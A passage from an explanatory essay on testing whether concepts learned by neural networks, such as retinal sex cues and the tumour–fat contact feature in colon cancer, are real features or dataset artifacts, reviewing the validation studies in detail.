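A learner can also fail to learn a real concept. Amateur Go players easily learn when a ring of stones is in danger, but Tseng and colleagues found that the best programs still couldn't represent this reliably after training on many examples in which the danger decided the game. The danger is a fact about Go, whether or not a particular learner can pick it up from a particular set of lessons.

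A concept can sometimes fail the test because it was taught badly, and the same concept might pass with a better lesson. Kim and colleagues point out that native speakers produce fluent sentences but struggle to explain the rules they follow. A network may similarly use a concept without being able to explain it, and researchers who extract the concept have to choose examples without knowing exactly what the examples should illustrate.

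Schut and colleagues treat teachability as part of what they mean by a concept, which makes sense when the aim is to teach. They chose grandmasters as students partly because new ideas from AlphaZero might be just within a grandmaster's reach. They refer to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. This zone differs between learners, so the same idea could fail the test with club players and pass it with grandmasters, even though whether the idea helps to win games doesn't depend on who takes the test.

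The grandmasters' scores didn't rise on 5 of the 13 concepts, but with so few puzzles per concept this could easily be chance, and the ideas may still be good chess. Doctors can't apply a concept themselves unless it can be taught to them, but an unteachable concept may still be a real sign of disease, and a hospital could use it by letting the network read the scans.

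## Tests that can separate a real feature from an artifact

The last of the four premises is that a concept's information holds beyond the collection it came from. To test this, researchers must either change something that a teachability test leaves fixed, such as the hospital or the image, or examine the patients by other means.

### Testing where the artifact should fail

The most direct test is to teach experts with scans from one hospital and test them on scans from another, where the suspected artifact isn't correlated with the disease. In both invented archives of chest scans, the pale band appears on 70% of diseased patients' scans and 5% of healthy patients' scans. If half the patients are ill, someone who diagnoses by the band alone is right 82.5% of the time.

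Suppose a third hospital uses the same scanner setting for everybody. If the band comes from a thickened membrane, the rule still scores 82.5%, but if it comes from the setting, the score falls to 50%. A fourth hospital might reverse the link by using the setting mainly for healthy people who come for screening. With the percentages swapped, the rule would score 17.5% if the band comes from the setting. The reversal creates a larger gap between the scores that the two explanations predict, so researchers need fewer cases to detect it.

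Researchers have to reverse the suspected cause of the concept without directly reversing the concept itself. If they picked diseased patients without the band and healthy patients with it, the band would look useless, but so would a real sign such as a thickened membrane if cases were picked the same way. They should instead choose cases by scanner setting or hospital, then see how often the band appears.

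A real feature can also be less accurate on data from another source, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network learned a shortcut. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to tell people's sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network correctly classified 86.5% of held-out photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, but only 78.6% of photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which were taken with a different camera model. Most of the drop seems to have come from diseased eyes and not from the camera. Disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina, appeared in 43% of the Moorfields photographs, and the network correctly classified 69.4% of those and 85.4% of the rest.

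The opposite error is more dangerous, because an artifact can pass if the outside hospital shares it, as many hospitals share the use of chest drains. Suppose that 80% of real concepts pass an external test. Artifacts also pass 80% of the time at hospitals that share them, but only 5% of the time at hospitals that don't. For a concept that starts with a 50% chance of being real, a pass then has these effects:

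| Chance that the outside hospital shares the artifact | Artifacts that pass | Chance that the concept is real after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 94% |
| 25% | 24% | 77% |
| 50% | 43% | 65% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why it matters to find out how the outside hospital makes and labels its images.

External tests can also give mixed results when researchers study several features at once. Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, used slides of bowel tumours from Graz in Austria to find features that predict whether the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Adding five such features to six factors that doctors already know raised the AUC from 0.716 to 0.740 on slides from Stanford University. Two of the five features were significant predictors in later cases from Graz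 and two at Stanford, but only one was significant in both. The others might be peculiar to one hospital, or the samples might have been too small to detect them reliably.

### Showing the same image with and without the cue

Researchers can change one thing in an image instead of changing the hospital, as Winkler and colleagues did when they added scale bars to photographs of moles. In a teachability test, researchers could prepare each scan with and without the band and randomly assign each expert one version. If taught experts call 60% of the scans diseased with the band and 25% without it, while untaught experts say 30% and 28%, then the lesson has made the band affect the taught experts' diagnoses. Differences between patients can't explain the result, because both versions show the same patients.

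This design shows which cue experts use, but not whether that cue is a real sign or an artifact, because experts who had learned a real sign would also change their answers when it was erased. The design is most useful for checking whether an unnamed concept is a known artifact. If experts' answers change when researchers erase a hospital tag, they have probably learned the tag. If the answers stay the same after researchers erase every artifact they know about, an unknown one may still be responsible.

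Rulers and tags are simple to edit, but a disease is harder to add convincingly. *RoentMod* describes a program that uses an image generator to add a disease to a chest X-ray from a text description. It is designed to preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy. A radiologist and a radiologist in training each examined 400 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of the X-rays. The researchers dropped the other two diseases from later tests because the program added them less reliably.

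They then added single diseases to films that had shown none, and ran existing networks on both versions. Every network's scores also changed for diseases they hadn't asked the program to add. Even in the least affected network, a foundation model called Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points, although a lung mass isn't a sign of, for example, a hernia.

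The edits can mislead, though. When the researchers asked the program to add other diseases, it often enlarged the heart as well. It did this in 92% of the films to which it added fluid in the lungs, which is medically plausible because heart failure can cause both, but also in 35% to 50% of the films for every other disease. If a network's score for an enlarged heart rises after an edit meant to add pneumonia, the network may be correctly detecting that the edit enlarged the heart. A generator also learns from hospital images, so it can reproduce the associations that researchers are trying to break.

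Edited images can introduce a new association. The researchers trained a network on a mix of real and edited films, which made it rely less on other diseases when scoring each one. But the network tended to score a disease too low when another was present. Each edit had added only one disease, so in the edited films one finding made the others less likely.

### Teaching a sham concept and a known artifact

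Besides a group taught a made-up concept, researchers can include a group taught a known artifact, such as a hospital tag, to see whether the tests would expose an artifact at all. Suppose that three groups of radiologists take a test on held-out cases and another at an outside hospital, with these changes in their scores:

| Lesson | Held-out cases | Outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Machine concept | +8 points | +7 points |
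| Sham concept | +5 points | +5 points |
| Known artifact | +11 points | −6 points |

After subtracting the effect of the sham lesson, the machine concept accounts for a gain of 3 points on the held-out cases and 2 points at the outside hospital. The outside test is informative because the radiologists who learned the tag did badly there. If they had gained 10 points instead, the outside hospital would share the artifact, and the machine concept's gain there would be weak evidence that it is a real feature.

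However, the known artifact can stand in only for artifacts of a similar kind. A hospital where tags fail to predict the disease might still use the same scanner settings as the first hospital. Teaching several artifacts, each to a different group of radiologists, would be better but would require many more participants.

The sham lesson needs to be as believable as the real one. Researchers could train a network on the same images with randomly shuffled labels, extract a concept from it with the same tools, and teach that concept. Before teaching it, they should check that it doesn't predict the true labels by chance.

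The group that learns the artifact also needs an explanation afterwards. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept making an AI system's errors after they stopped using it, so doctors might go on to use the artifact when diagnosing patients. Medical students who aren't yet making diagnoses would be safer participants, though they may learn differently from specialists.

### Predicting labels that the image should not contain

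Networks have predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays, which suggests an easy test to run before teaching a feature to experts. Researchers can train a network to predict something the patient's body shouldn't reveal, such as the date of the scan. If the network succeeds, the archive contains artifacts that a network trained to predict disease could also use.

Krogue and colleagues discovered such a trace in the Graz archive. Technicians there had scanned most slides from patients without lymph node spread before turning to most of the slides from patients with spread. An early version of the network gave higher probabilities of spread to slides scanned after a certain date, even when the cancer hadn't spread. The researchers searched the scanning notes, files and slides but never found what had changed. In the end, they removed all slides scanned before that date from the development data.

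Their comparison among patients without spread is more informative than a test of the whole archive, because it shows that the network's answers depended on the date. Researchers could examine a taught concept in the same way. Let C be an expert's reading of the concept, D whether the patient has the disease, and S a property of the image collection, such as the date or the scanner. If S affects the concept only through the disease, then

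P(C | D, S) = P(C | D)

One test compares how often a feature appears in diseased patients under two scanner settings. In a hypothetical archive where one setting causes a pale band, diseased patients have the band only if technicians used that setting. If a thickened membrane causes the band, it should be equally common under both settings, provided the patients are similar. But sicker patients may get a different scanner and also have a thicker membrane. A real sign could then fail the test unless researchers compared patients with equally severe disease.

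A network's success with very poor images is another warning sign, but an ambiguous one. Korot and colleagues gave their network 714 photographs that retina specialists had judged too poor to grade, and it still identified the person's sex in 77.0% of them. They suggest that the network detected subtle differences in brightness that people probably can't see. These differences might come from the eye or from how the photographs were made.

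### Looking for evidence in the patient's body

A biological explanation can support a concept if it predicts something that researchers can check without the original images. For example, if a disease thickens a membrane, a pathologist should be able to measure the thickening in tissue from patients whose images show the pale band, and no scanner setting could produce that result.

Plausible explanations are easy to find after the fact, so they are much weaker evidence than a successful prediction. When Wulczyn and colleagues found that tumour cells next to fat predicted poor survival in bowel cancer, they offered several possible reasons. The fat might reflect obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, fat cells might help the cancer grow, or the feature might mark a tumour with an irregular edge. All of these are plausible, but they lead to different predictions, and nobody had yet tested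 them for this feature.

### Telling men's eyes from women's

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues taught people a set of machine-derived features and tested them against an independent answer key. They chose the task of predicting a patient's sex from a retinal photograph because networks can do this and ophthalmologists can't. The task has little medical use, but hospitals already record each patient's sex.

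The researchers trained a network to classify photographs of healthy eyes as male or female, using 3,146 from a public collection and 1,600 from Vancouver General Hospital. On held-out photographs, it reached an AUC of 0.66 for the public collection and 0.73 for Vancouver. They then studied heat maps and used a program to alter photographs until the network classified them more strongly as male or female. In the "male" versions, thick, vessel-like tubes appeared and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, became more prominent.

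Delavari and colleagues treated these pictures as a source of ideas and turned them into 14 hypotheses that they could measure. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and reported that nine held up, then tested nine on another 400 and confirmed five. The table gives the size of each confirmed difference between male and female eyes, in standard deviations:

| In male eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
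|---|---|---|
| More junctions between vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |

All five differences shrank in the second test. This is common when researchers keep only the differences that look large in a small sample, which is why the second set of photographs was necessary. The evidence for some of the five is also fairly weak. The published significance levels match one-sided tests, which are defensible because Delavari and colleagues had predicted the direction of each difference, but only the first three in the table would remain significant with two-sided tests. The 500 photographs also apparently came from 367 patients, so some showed the two eyes of the same person and weren't independent.

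The first test also has a small discrepancy. Its results list ten differences that are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the tenth, in how much of the central retina the vessels cover, is missing from the second test.

Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs tried to pick the male eye in each of 100 male-female pairs, without being told whether they were right. They then had a lesson of about 15 minutes, which described the features and gave them 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards they took another 100-pair test.

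The ophthalmologists' average rose from 51.6%, no better than guessing, to 65.9%, so they still got about a third of the pairs wrong. The novices improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues report the ophthalmologists' gain as an effect size of d = 2.63, which is the average gain (about 14.3 points) divided by the typical spread of scores between people (about 5.4 points). The effect size is large because the ophthalmologists all scored similarly.

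The study had no untaught or sham-lesson group. That matters less here than in the chess study, since people who start at chance and get no feedback have little to learn from practice. But the lesson combined an explanation of the features with 50 labelled pairs, so participants could have learned something other than those features from the feedback.

A rough calculation suggests that they may have. If a feature has a bell-shaped distribution in both sexes and the averages differ by d standard deviations, always choosing the eye with more of it gives the right answer with probability

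P(correct) = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Counting vessel junctions perfectly would give a score of about 58%. All five features together would give about 65% if they were independent, but junctions, branches and total length describe the same network of vessels. Using just one of those three with the other two features would give about 62%. The participants scored about 66%. They may have judged the vessels more accurately than the software measured them, or the test pairs may have differed more than the 400 photographs. They may also have used a cue that nobody had described to them. Testing a group given the 50 labelled pairs with a sham explanation would help decide among these possibilities.

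It is also unclear whether cameras or framing contributed. The public collection's photographs came from many cameras, but the photographs for testing the hypotheses came from the same Vancouver department that had supplied part of the training set, so they were held-out cases rather than an external test. Delavari and colleagues report no check on whether camera models or settings differed between photographs of men and women.

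They did correct two measurements, the size of the optic disc and the size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea, for how much of the retina a photograph shows. Their formulas divide both by the distance between the fovea and the optic disc. The formulas show no such correction for the number of junctions, the number of branches or the total length of vessels, all of which would increase in a wider view because it would include more vessels. Those three features passed the final test, while the two corrected ones failed it.

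Framing could explain the result only if the department photographed men and women differently, and there is no obvious reason it would have. All the eyes were healthy, the sexes were similar in age, and both sets had equal numbers of left and right eyes. Still, researchers could easily check by comparing men and women photographed with the same camera and field of view, and then repeating the test at another hospital.

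The network of Korot and colleagues kept most of its accuracy at Moorfields, which makes it more likely that the retina contains information about sex. However, both cameras came from the same manufacturer, and some patients may have been in both datasets. The result also doesn't show that this network used the five features from Vancouver.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, later studied people whose eyes had been damaged by diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar control, and their networks still reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Those differences between patients are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the study didn't match cameras or retest the five features.

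### Tumour cells next to fat

Stronger external evidence supports the tumour adipose feature found by Wulczyn and colleagues. To find out what their survival network was responding to, they cut 100,000 small patches from the tumour areas of slides in the Graz archive. They sorted the patches into 200 groups using a second network, which had been trained to judge how similar everyday pictures are. They then measured how well the mix of groups in each patient's tumour explained the survival network's score.

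Established factors such as tumour grade explained 18% of the variation in the scores, whereas the 200 groups explained 73% to 80%. Patches in the highest-scoring group had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest group, and mostly showed small clusters of tumour cells beside fat. The amount of this feature in a tumour predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole network did, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68 on two sets of patients.

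Five members of the research team, two of them pathologists, then learned to recognise the feature. They studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and classified 200 new ones. The pathologists classified 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches correctly, and the other three classified 90.0% to 95.5% correctly. These scores measured agreement with the computer's own grouping, which served as the answer key.

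There were good reasons to suspect an artifact. The network came from the archive in which scan date later turned out to predict the spread of cancer. One of the ten groups that best explained its scores consisted of out-of-focus regions, which reflect the scanning more than the tumour. The feature might also have been a proxy for tumour depth, a known risk factor, since a bowel tumour usually reaches a lot of fat only after growing through the muscle of the bowel wall. But the feature still predicted survival among tumours of similar depth.

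*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the feature at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists learned it from the Graz examples and some local cases, then examined slides from 258 patients without knowing their outcomes. They viewed glass slides under ordinary microscopes, so traces left by a digital scanner couldn't have influenced their judgments.

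The raters found the feature in 120 tumours and classed it as widespread in 63 of them. In 90% of cases, they agreed on whether it was widespread. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69. This is similar to the agreement on features that pathologists already use.

L'Imperio and colleagues compared death rates using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that one group's death rate at any given time is twice the other's. Patients with the feature in more than one place had a hazard ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause, after adjustment for cancer stage. For death from the cancer itself, the ratio was 1.86, but the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.95 to 3.62), partly because only 36 patients died of it.

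The amount of the feature mattered more than its presence. Compared with patients who had none, those with widespread involvement had a hazard ratio of 1.87 for death from any cause. The hazard ratio was 0.91 for patients with the feature in a single place and 1.00 for those with it in a few places. Neither figure suggests extra risk, but both groups were small and their confidence intervals were wide.

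Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) showed that pathologists taught a machine-learned feature could recognise it at a new hospital, and that their readings predicted survival. The team calls this the first demonstration, to its knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. But nobody measured how well the same pathologists predicted survival before the lesson, so the study doesn't show that learning the feature improved their predictions.

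### A sign that pathologists found for themselves

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, found a similar sign with an ordinary microscope. They call it SARIFA, short for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas". A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, directly touches fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge. According to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, the two teams published in the same year. An artifact of the Graz archive could hardly have led pathologists in Augsburg to almost the same sign.

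In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) brought members of both teams together to compare the signs. They found SARIFA in 117 of the 175 patches (66.9%) that the computer had assigned to the tumour adipose feature. It was in all 25 of the most typical patches and in none of 125 patches from outside the group. Most of the remaining third showed tumour cells near fat but separated from it by other tissue. In some, only mucus touched the fat, and a few showed inflammation or clusters of nerve cells that resembled cancer.

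Reitsam and colleagues examined 207 tumours from a public American collection to find out whether direct contact mattered. They counted all 69 SARIFA-positive tumours as also having the tumour adipose feature. Among the 138 SARIFA-negative tumours, 45 had the feature, but it had no statistically significant link to survival in that group.

This suggests that most of the risk comes from direct contact, but the sample was too small to show that nearness alone is harmless. Patients with the feature had somewhat shorter survival, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22 for death from any cause). If 30 of the 138 patients had died during the study, for example, the hazard ratio would have had to exceed about 2.1 to be significant.

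Reitsam and colleagues also looked for biological evidence and found that two genes involved in handling fat, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in tumours with the feature. Patients with high activity of these genes generally had worse outcomes. But fat cells make a lot of *FABP4*, and the measurements came from whole tissue samples, so some of the difference may be due to the extra fat in these samples. Measuring gene activity cell by cell would show whether the tumour cells had changed.

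The evidence about survival is stronger. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined results from eight groups of patients in Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and the United States. SARIFA-positive patients had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from their cancer (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01, 5,932 patients) and 1.53 for death from any cause (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.68, 4,545 patients). The results had been adjusted for other risk factors before they were combined, and they were similar across the groups.

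SARIFA is rare in early tumours, which mostly haven't reached the fat, so tumour depth is again an obvious rival explanation. But in a large Dutch study, SARIFA predicted worse survival separately in tumours that had grown through the muscle and in those that had grown further. All the studies looked back at existing records, and two members of the team that introduced SARIFA helped write the meta-analysis. There were also too few studies to check whether negative results had gone unpublished. Even so, an artifact of one hospital's methods is now a very unlikely explanation.

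The meta-analysis also counts networks that found similar features as independent support. One of these, trained by Krogue and colleagues, picked out fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells. It is not fully independent, because it used the same Graz archive and the same general method of grouping patches. Only 11 of its 35 published examples showed direct contact between tumour and fat.

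The tumour adipose feature was therefore close to something real, but it was probably too broad. In the American collection, 69 of the 114 tumours with the feature (about 61%) had direct contact. If direct contact has a hazard ratio of 1.77 and nearness alone adds no risk, the average ratio for the whole group is about 1.47. Pathologists who learned the broader feature would warn some patients of a risk they don't have. The original recognition test, with scores of 87.0% and 90.5%, couldn't have detected this problem because nearness and direct contact both counted as correct.
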